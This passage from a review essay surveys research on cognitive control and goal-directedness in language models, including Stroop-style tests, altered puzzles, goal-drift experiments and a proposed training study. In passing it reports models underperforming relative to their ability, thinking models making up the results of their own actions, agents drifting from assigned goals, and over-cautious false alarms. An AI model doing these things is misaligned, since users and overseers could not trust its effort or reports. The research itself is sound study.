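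That reply shows how reasoning can come too late to affect the first answer. It doesn't prove that the order caused the low scores, because the app's prompt differed in many other ways, including its length and the role it gave the model. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the question without the four steps, so it's unclear how much the steps helped the newer model.

Models often fail to use knowledge they have. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres underwater, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected the items using another model's failures, so these scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary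 use.

Some models mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues then asked four of them about the same facts without the surrounding task. They answered satisfactorily in more than 90% of these cases, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures.

Their figures exaggerate how often models disregard a problem they have noticed. They report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the problem, but that excludes the answers in which it recognized the problem and declined. Including them lowers the figure to about 56%.

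Two of the models avoided many more of the traps when told to check first whether the request was possible. But every request in the test was impossible, so a model that had become more likely to call any request impossible would have improved just as much. Jo's experiments have the same weakness, since driving was always the right answer.

### Testing both versions

Li and colleagues addressed this problem with 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the best answer. In one pair, a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. In another, the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is fine. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the answer that fits the hidden requirement.

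| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The first column shows hits and the second shows false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it also chose the more cautious answer on 18% of the questions where caution was unnecessary. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which people largely agreed.

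Questions like the original, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When this requirement applied, the ten models chose the right answer 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time.

Prompts helped much less on these pairs than in Jo's experiments. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the conditions for achieving the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the score, measured as hits minus false alarms. DeepSeek R1 gained a statistically reliable 4 percentage points when asked to break the goal into steps. Listing the conditions raised GPT-5.4's false alarms by 5 points and left its hits almost unchanged. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing,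 raised DeepSeek R1's false alarms by 31 points.

These results may underestimate what reasoning can do. The model was asked to answer on the first line, so any steps in its visible reply would have come after the answer. Only reasoning before the reply could have changed its choice. Jo's follow-up suggests that answering first can prevent an otherwise useful instruction from working. A fairer test would use the same pairs and have the model write its reasoning first.

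## Stroop and other laboratory control tests given to language models

Researchers have also given language models tasks psychologists use to measure cognitive control in people. They can then compare the models' scores with published human scores, but the comparison means little unless the task tests the same thing in both.

Three common control tasks are the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks. In the flanker task, people respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours, so the correct response to ← ← → ← ← is "right". In the go/no-go task, they press a button when they see one colour and do nothing when they see another. Most trials usually call for a press, so pressing becomes a habit.

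### What the text versions leave out

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned 13 psychological tasks, including these three, into text and gave them to 54 open models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters.

In their Stroop task, a written label replaces the ink. A model therefore reads both the word and the label, which largely removes the imbalance that Cohen and colleagues built into their network by giving it more practice at reading words than at naming colours. The model may still favour the word for some other reason.

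The text versions also have no time limit. In people, the conflict mainly slows responses, but a model that answers directly has no comparable reaction time, so Hou and colleagues could only count errors.

In the go/no-go task, a person who withholds has to stop a practised finger movement, whereas the model writes a word either way, PRESS or WITHHOLD.

Hou and colleagues took their human scores from earlier studies of the original tasks and didn't test anyone on the text versions. Any difference between people and models could therefore come partly from the change in format. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions and response format as the AI system, which would avoid this problem.

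### Results from 54 models

On the Stroop task, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% when the word and the colour matched to 92.5% when they conflicted. The models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. On conflict trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. These answers made up about 84% of the models' errors on those trials, so most of the errors came from repeating the word rather than guessing. The models' 92.6% on matching trials is weak evidence that they identified the colour, because a model that always repeats the word gets every matching trial right.

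For the Stroop and flanker tasks, the table shows the percentage points that conflict added to the error rate. For go/no-go, it shows how often people or models pressed when they should not have.

| Task | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Flanker | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
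| Go/no-go | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

The nine largest models gave the word instead of its color on about 13% of the Stroop conflict trials, and only four of them did so more often than people. With so few models, they may show no more interference than people do. Hou and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between size and Stroop interference across all the models, so the improvement in the largest ones is at most weak evidence that size reduces interference.

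In the flanker test, conflicting arrows raised the error rate by about 38 percentage points among the 18 models that beat chance on the matching trials, where all the arrows point the same way. The average effect across all 54 models is smaller because the other 36 did no better than chance even on the matching trials, so conflict could not lower their accuracy much.

On the go/no-go task, the models as a group pressed when they shouldn't have about as often as people did, and the nine largest models never made this error. This is weak evidence that the largest models have better self-control than people, because people had a deadline and a habit of pressing, and the models had neither.

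### Finding the middle letter

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, used a flanker task made of letters. The model replies "A" if the middle letter is X or C, and "L" if it is V or B. The right reply to BBCBB is therefore "A", although the four Bs call for "L". They tested six open models from 2024, using 30 versions of the prompt.

On conflict trials, the models were right 40 to 60% of the time, compared with 93 to 96% for people. Even when a model was right, it gave the correct reply a lower probability than on matching trials. Wang's experiment with redefined words found a similar effect, which accuracy scores alone would miss.

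Some of these errors may have come from trouble finding the middle letter in rows of 5 to 11 letters, rather than from a failure to ignore its neighbours. This trouble would not cause errors on matching trials, where every letter calls for the same reply. A tester could check for it by asking for the middle letter of a row like KTCRM, where no letter repeats. A model that fails this test has a problem with position, regardless of how well it handles conflict.

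Written reasoning removed most of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 47.1% of conflict trials, and a reasoning version of it on 91.0%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 63.8% to 98.5%. The models typically wrote several hundred tokens to find one letter, and just as many on matching trials as on conflict trials. People take longer on conflict trials, so reasoning length was not a substitute for reaction time here.

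A model can also fail a control test without showing the habit the test is meant to detect. De Langis and colleagues gave language models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which requires working out a sorting rule from feedback. The rule then changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right, and a typical mistake is to keep applying the old rule. The models got between 12% and 52% right, depending on the model and the prompt, but they applied the old rule on at most 10% of trials, compared with 12% for people. They mostly failed to learn the current rule, so they had no old rule to keep applying after a change.

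### Newer models and easier prompts

Two fairly small models did much better on a conflict task. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) tested Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B with thinking switched off. One task showed three digits, such as 1 0 0, and asked for the value of the digit that differs from the other two. Both models answered correctly every time.

They also used a Stroop task but don't report the models' accuracy on it. The prompt describes a word and its ink in a plain sentence, tells the model to "Respond with the ink color, not the word itself", and offers two numbered colours.

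Size can't explain why these two models did so well when most models in the other two studies struggled, because both have well under 27 billion parameters. They are newer than the six 2024 models that de Langis and colleagues tested, and later training may have made them better at following instructions. De Langis and colleagues also used Qwen3 8B in some experiments, but they report no flanker score for it, so we can't compare the results directly.

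Kean and Boix-Adsera's tasks also look easier. In the human version of the digit task, people press numbered buttons, so a digit's position can suggest the wrong button. They replaced the buttons with options labelled A and B, which removes that source of conflict. In their Stroop task, the model replies with "1" or "2", so it can't fail by just repeating the colour word. The letter flanker task is more demanding, because the model has to find the middle letter and then apply an arbitrary code.

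Nobody has given all of these models the same prompts, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks. Prompt wording probably matters, since de Langis and colleagues found that flanker scores varied considerably across their 30 prompts.

### Long lists of coloured words

Models that accept images can take a Stroop task with real colours. Patel, Wang and Fan showed such models pictures of up to 40 coloured words and asked them to name the colours. Their conference abstract, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), reports that accuracy on words shown in a conflicting colour fell towards chance as the lists grew, while the models still read the words almost perfectly.

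In the published study, as reported in EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test* (2026), GPT-4o named 91% of the conflicting colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained accurate in lists of up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, 2025 models that stronger ones have since replaced.

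Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that the models named colours almost perfectly, even in long lists, when strings of Xs replaced the words. So neither poor colour vision nor list length alone explains the decline. It occurred only when long lists contained words that competed with the colours.

Some of the models could write and run code, and when they did, they tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel told Dolan that this defeats the purpose of the test, much as a person could cheat by blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure the suppression of reading, but how a model avoids the habit matters much less if the goal is only to learn whether it will give the required answer.

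### Values that have been overwritten

In these tasks, the competing response is either a well-practised habit or something right next to the target. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) instead tests competition from earlier parts of a long prompt. Its prompts repeatedly change the values of up to 46 categories. "Visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape. The model has to give the last value for each category, and every earlier value is a possible wrong answer.

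Wang and Sun varied the number of values per category from 3 to 400. In all the models, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. In most errors, the models returned values that later ones had replaced. Larger models coped better as the number of values grew, but a model's maximum prompt length made no significant difference. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun added competing values while keeping the prompt length constant, so longer prompts can't be the whole explanation.

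Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier values helped only slightly, and having them describe the task's goal before answering didn't prevent the decline either. This resembles goal neglect in people.

### How these tasks differ from memo traps and altered puzzles

In their framework for measuring AI systems, Burnell and colleagues separate three abilities that these tests tend to mix. Inhibitory control is the ability to withhold or change a learned or habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal. Goal maintenance is the ability to keep a goal in place so that it continues to direct action. Conflict resolution is the ability to choose an appropriate action when information, goals or responses compete.

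A memo trap mainly tests inhibitory control, because the model learned the proverb before it saw the prompt. The flanker task is closer to conflict resolution, because the wrong answer comes from the neighbouring symbols. The long colour lists also test goal maintenance, because the model has to keep following the instruction to name the colour from one word to the next. Wang and Sun's task involves both conflict resolution and the ability to discard outdated information, which Burnell and colleagues list separately under memory.

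The tests also differ in how much the prompt tells the model and how easily a tester can produce more items.

| Test | Source of the competing response | Does the prompt state the rule? | Can a tester make many similar items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | The colour word and, with real colours, the habit of reading | Yes | Yes |
| Flanker | Neighbouring symbols | Yes | Yes |
| Go/no-go | A habit of pressing, if there is one | Yes | Yes |
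| Overwritten values | Earlier values in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Memo trap | A memorized phrase | Yes | Only with more well-known phrases |
| Altered puzzle | A memorized puzzle and its solution | Usually not | Only with more well-known puzzles or new changes |

A tester can generate thousands of flanker rows to estimate a model's error rate precisely. Altered puzzles are scarcer, and many in a set may be variations on the same few originals. Asking a model the same puzzle 100 times shows how consistently it answers that puzzle, but not how it would do on others.

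Repetition causes a different problem with people. Someone who has fallen for one altered puzzle will probably read the next one more carefully, whereas the written word can still interfere with naming the ink color after hundreds of Stroop trials.

A model that recognizes an altered puzzle may recall the wrong solution, whereas one that recognizes the Stroop task recalls the right instruction but can still make mistakes. EurekAlert! describes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, without instructions. It identified the Stroop task but got only seven of the ten right.

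### Whether the scores go together

If all these tests measured one general ability to override habits, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. None of these studies gave the same models both a laboratory control task and a set of memo traps or altered puzzles, so there is no direct evidence that the scores are correlated.

Even the laboratory tasks show little sign of a common ability. Hou and colleagues grouped Stroop, flanker and go/no-go as "cognitive control" and put the other ten tasks into four more groups. They then tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on a given task, beyond what its general performance predicted. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by 3%, which could easily be chance, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Replacing overall scores with measures such as the errors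 added by conflict didn't help either.

The similarities between the scores were mostly related to model size, since larger models tended to do better across the tasks. Two control tests could therefore correlate just because stronger models do better on both. Memo Trap might not fit even that pattern, because larger models often scored lower on it in the original contest, although those models were different and much older.

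Reasoning ability could also make a model's results on Stroop tests and altered puzzles differ. When Kean and Boix-Adsera removed one or two dimensions of the activations in a middle layer, accuracy on simple logic problems fell to about chance, while performance on Stroop and several other tasks hardly changed. An altered puzzle often requires a model to use logic as well as resist the familiar answer, so a model could fail the puzzle and still do well on a Stroop test.

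A useful study would give several dozen models Stroop items, memo traps and altered puzzles, each with a matched version that has no competing answer. Researchers could measure how much the competing answer lowers each model's performance on each test, and check whether these drops correlate across tests among models of similar general ability.

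## What success and failure show about a model's goals

When a prompt asks for a sentence that ends in "heavier" and the model ends "Absence makes the heart grow" that way, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a goal and acts on it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The model acted against its strongest association.
2. Something must have favoured the weaker response.
3. The best explanation is a state inside the model that represents the task.
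4. If the model's behaviour depends on such a state, a goal is guiding it.

"Fonder" is the strongest association only when the proverb appears on its own. Once the instruction is in the prompt, "heavier" may be more probable, so a tester has to measure the prior without the instruction, as Wang did with redefined words. A model that solves an altered version of a famous puzzle also has nothing to override if it never learned the original. Most of the people who answered Fascendini and colleagues' riddles had never learned the originals.

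When a model gives the weaker response, almost by definition something favoured it, but the cause could be very simple. The required word is in the prompt, so a general tendency to repeat recent words would favour it even if the model had no representation of any task.

We need better evidence to show that the model represents the task. Wang restored the lost margin by patching three positions, which showed that the activations there carried the effect of the definition, but those activations may represent only what one word means. Ji and colleagues' robot experiment comes closer to showing that a model represents its task, because the signal they amplified depended on the instruction, and amplifying it made the robot follow the instruction more often.

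Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey philosophers' requirements for a mental representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state must carry information about something, help cause the system's behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or have acquired its role through a selection process. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. One of their examples is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe, a small program trained to read information from the model's activations, recovered the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%.

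Goldstein and Levinstein think that to have a goal, a system needs stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They consider two accounts of what this involves. On interpretationism, a system has a desire if attributing that desire best explains its behaviour. On representationalism, it needs an internal state that plays the right part in producing the behaviour. Completing one proverb is weak evidence of a goal on either account, because it is a single action in a single situation.

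They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variation. Only the second reply would give the model a goal that persists across conversations.

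### Control as prediction

A sceptic can object that a language model only computes which token is likely to come next. A request for a quote that ends in "heavy" makes such a quote more likely, so on this view a model that writes one has made an ordinary prediction and has not overridden anything.

This description may be accurate, but a similar one fits people. In the network of Cohen and colleagues, a task unit makes one pathway more responsive, and the network produces the response with more support. We don't conclude from this that someone who names ink colours has no goal, because we know that the person's intention also directs their attention and leads them to correct slips, among other things. We should therefore ask what else the biasing state does in a model.

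Sripada (2021), in *The atoms of self-control*, gives a detailed account of how people override habitual responses. A stimulus triggers a "response pulse", a state that lasts a fraction of a second and produces a response unless something intervenes. Executive mechanisms hold the instructions in working memory and detect when a pulse conflicts with them. They compare the benefits and drawbacks of intervening, and can then stop a movement, redirect attention or suppress a memory. The mechanisms that produce the pulses have no direct access to the instructions, so the wrong pulse keeps coming back. Sripada argues that everyday self-control, such as resisting a craving, consists of skilled sequences of these small interventions.

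Language models match this account only in part. They have no such barrier between habits and instructions, since every layer can use the whole prompt. In Wang's experiment, the new definition seems to have removed most of the old meaning's influence, whereas Sripada's response pulses arise regardless of what the person is trying to do. The flanker results of de Langis and colleagues also show little sign of monitoring, since the models wrote as much reasoning when the letters agreed as when they conflicted. A reasoning model fits the account better if it starts on the seven-crossing solution, writes that the farmer has only a goat, and then changes its answer.

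These differences make success on a Stroop-like test poor evidence that a language model exercises self-control as people do. They don't rule out goals in language models, because a goal could guide a system that works quite differently from a person.

### Goals that the prompt leaves out

Even if a prompted goal guides the model in a memo trap, that doesn't show that the model has any standing goals. The goal comes from the instruction in the prompt, and without it the model goes back to "fonder". Goldstein and Levinstein have a similar worry about agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. The user supplies the agent's objective, and nothing carries over between sessions.

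Altered puzzles partly avoid this problem because the prompt contains no instruction to resist the famous solution. If a model answers that a farmer with one goat needs one crossing, it may have a standing goal of answering the question as asked. But a trained habit of careful reading would explain the answer just as well, and instruction tuning could produce either.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. Habits run automatically and are relatively insensitive to the value of the outcome, while goal-directed behaviour consists of actions chosen for their outcomes. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) emphasizes flexibility, meaning that a goal-directed agent can reach the same end from many starting points and can usually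 get around obstacles.

A model that aims to answer the question as asked should give the trick answer when a riddle needs one and the literal answer when it doesn't. A model that treats every riddle as altered would do badly on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between the two kinds of answer far better than most of the models Fascendini and colleagues tested. This selectivity is evidence of that aim, but it isn't conclusive, because a habit can also depend on fairly subtle cues.

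A model with a goal should also be able to pursue it in different ways. Some of the models in Patel's study solved the colour-naming task by writing code, which avoided the conflict that a Stroop test is meant to measure. But this is still some evidence of a goal, because they found another way to the required answer. Writing code for image tasks could itself be a habit, so a more convincing test would be to block whichever method a model chooses and see whether it finds another.

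When a model succeeds on unfamiliar forms of a task, that is evidence that it isn't just following a narrow habit. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the Othello researchers trained their model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games as well as the others. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o and similar models could not solve simple variants of Cheryl's birthday, a logic puzzle that requires reasoning about other people's beliefs.

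Finally, a goal should persist through distraction. Persistence is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a model that simply repeats its earlier behaviour will also appear to persist.

### Which goal it is

Even if a model did well on all of these tests, its goal could remain unclear. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this the problem of granularity. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A model that solves altered puzzles may aim to answer the question as asked, to give users what they want, or to produce answers that people would rate highly.

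People observing animals can start with reasonable guesses about the animals' drives, such as feeding and fleeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is much less clear what drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. In conversation, it is also hard to separate what a model says from what it does. If someone claims to be saving money and then spends it all, we trust the spending over the claim, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two pieces of text to compare.

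Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score reflects how well a particular formal model fits the system. This is a reason to be cautious about any one score, but a tester can still rule out some goals without identifying one exactly, because goals that lead to the same answer on one prompt can lead to different answers on another. For example, if a user has obviously mistyped the boat's weight limit, a model that aims to answer the question as asked will respond differently from one that aims to give the user what they want.

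Success or failure on a prompt doesn't always reveal a model's goals. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, the maze contains no cheese, so every path is equally good and the mouse's movements can't show whether it wants cheese. Unaltered puzzles have the same weakness, because a model can reach the same answer from memory or by reading carefully.

### What errors show

People with clear goals also make mistakes. According to Sripada, people who fully understand a conflict task and are highly motivated still have impulses toward the wrong response after hundreds of trials, and people showing goal neglect can even explain the rule they are failing to follow. A model that answers "fonder" has shown weak control in that case, but it may still have had the goal.

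This defence could excuse any failure, so it needs limits. If the instruction doesn't change the margin at all, there is no sign that the model adopted the goal. It also counts against a model if it has the ability that a task requires and doesn't use it. Everitt and colleagues built a measure around this idea:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

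A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so repeated measurements help. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model estimated a height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it made full use of that ability. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

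They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, leaving out thinking models because those often made up the results of their own actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models fell short of 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to bring it to its full ability.

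A low score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model with that aim or habit would take too few measurements. A high number of measurements isn't clear evidence of effort either, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same one.

An error can also come from a mistaken picture of the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes towards a goal square. They trained a probe to decode from the model's activations where the model represented itself, the goal and the walls as being. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded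 maze.

Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the failures to faulty internal maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% figure probably overstates that share, because the model has only four possible moves and more than one can be right, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fit the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

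Some of its other errors look more like habit. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always suppress this association. But the prompt explained what the key was, which may have implied that it was useful. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

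### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. In their experiment, an agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt (the developer's initial instructions) tells it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News stories and emails then push it towards the other goal without ordering it to change.

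Drift scores ranged from 0, meaning no more drift than in an undisturbed run, to 1. Given a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other consideration reduced the drift significantly.

A model could behave steadily in this test by copying its own earlier trades. Arike and colleagues therefore also had the agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to the original one, so that continuing the pattern would be wrong. All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps. The models more often failed to sell old shares than bought the wrong new ones.

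To test whether copying caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's replies during the temporary phase with random strings. The agents drifted more when the context contained more of these strings. Filling the same space with one repeated token had much less effect, so the length of the context doesn't explain the drift. They call this evidence "only suggestive", because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they are right, the competing habit comes from the context, as in Pattern Match Suppression.

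Newer models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal almost perfectly through 30 steps of pressure. They then had the models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

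Taking over after a long temporary phase was harder still, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited. The prompt required them to use the whole budget. This failure is much more specific than losing the goal and resembles goal neglect. A test that only asked the models to state their goal would not have detected it.

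Changing the system prompt partway through a model's own run had a similar effect on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently stuck to the old goal, while the thinking version usually switched to the new one. Both goals came from the system prompt. Neither of these studies, nor the one by Everitt and colleagues, tested goals a model acquired in training.

### Preferences that don't motivate

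Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, come closer to measuring standing goals. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used each model's choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94% of the choices the researchers had held back for testing.

They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, framed as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. If the rankings reflected what the models wanted, the models should have written better when competing for outcomes they had ranked high.

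The models wrote no better, or only slightly better, for the preferred outcome. That text won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). Text written after direct encouragement to try hard won 76.8%, and the encouragement made a reliable difference in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. These controls make the result much more informative than a null result alone, although the confidence interval allows for a small effect.

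On the interpretationist account, a preference that appears only when someone asks about it is unlikely to be a goal. A standing goal should also influence other behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman looked for that influence where it would be easy to see.

The writing got worse when winning would fund something harmful. It won only 40.5% of comparisons with text from a prompt that mentioned no sponsor or cause, even after the researchers removed refusals. Nothing in the prompt asked for worse work, so one possible explanation is that the model aimed not to help harmful causes. Training to refuse harmful requests could also produce low-effort answers out of habit. In addition, the two prompts matched less closely than in the main experiment, because only one mentioned a sponsor.

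### An experiment on standing goals

Researchers could learn more by training a known aim into a model, leaving it out of the prompt, and setting it against a memorized answer. The classic jug puzzle suits this well, because there are two standard ways to measure 4 gallons with a 3-gallon and a 5-gallon jug:

- Fill the 5-gallon jug and pour from it into the 3-gallon jug, leaving 2 gallons. Empty the 3-gallon jug, pour in the 2 gallons, refill the 5-gallon jug and top up the smaller one. This takes six steps and 10 gallons from the tap.
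- Fill the 3-gallon jug and pour it into the 5-gallon jug. Fill it again and top up the larger jug, leaving 1 gallon. Empty the larger jug, pour in the 1 gallon, then add another 3. This takes eight steps and 9 gallons.

Both solutions are correct, so a general aim to answer correctly gives no reason to choose one over the other. The researchers would first check that the model normally gives the shorter solution, which starts with the 5-gallon jug.

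Researchers would then train one copy of the model to draw as little tap water as possible, using examples about cooking, gardening and cleaning. The examples would contain no jug puzzles and would never state the aim. A control copy would train on the same situations, but with choices that ignored water use. A third copy would learn a simple habit of using the smaller container first, which also leads to the eight-step solution.

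Changing the target to 2 gallons distinguishes the aim of saving tap water from the habit. Starting with the 5-gallon jug now takes 5 gallons of tap water, while starting with the smaller one takes 12. Another version changes the value of the outcome, much as psychologists test whether an animal keeps working for food it no longer wants. If the water comes from a flooded cellar, using less of it saves no tap water, so a model with that aim should go back to the memorized solution. The table shows which jug each copy should fill first.

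| What determines the answer | 4 gallons, tap | 2 gallons, tap | 4 gallons, flooded cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim to save tap water | 3-gallon | 5-gallon | 5-gallon |
| Habit of using the smaller container first | 3-gallon | 3-gallon | 3-gallon |
| Memorized or shortest solution | 5-gallon | 5-gallon | 5-gallon |

Asking only which jug to fill first would let the researchers measure the margin between "3" and "5". If the water-saving copy still chose the 5-gallon jug, but by a smaller margin than the control copy, the aim of saving water would have influenced the answer somewhat without overriding the memorized solution.

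A few more prompts would help explain a failure. The two solutions differ by only one gallon, so the model may not work out which uses less water. Stating the aim in the prompt would show whether it can. A version with tanks of 6 and 10 litres and a target of 8 litres has the same two solutions but looks less like the famous puzzle. If the water-saving copy chose the economical solution there but not in the original, the memorized answer probably caused the failure. The researchers could also put unrelated text before the puzzle to see whether the aim persists.

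The problem of granularity would remain, because a model trained to save water might learn to pour away as little as possible instead of drawing as little as possible. The six-step solution pours away 3 gallons and the eight-step one pours away 5, so the familiar answer fits this slightly different aim better. The training examples would have to include cases where drawing less means pouring away more.

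If the water-saving copy followed the pattern in the table across many differently worded puzzles, that would be good evidence of an aim that comes from training and guides behaviour without a prompt. An interpretationist might well call it a goal. A representationalist would also want to find the internal state responsible, which could be difficult. In Arghal and colleagues' preliminary patching experiments, changing a single layer did not affect the model's moves, and only changing all layers at once did.

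A positive result would show that the method can detect a standing goal. Without knowing that, researchers could learn little from a negative result on an ordinary model. A positive result wouldn't show that ordinary models have standing goals, since the researchers would have given this model its goal.
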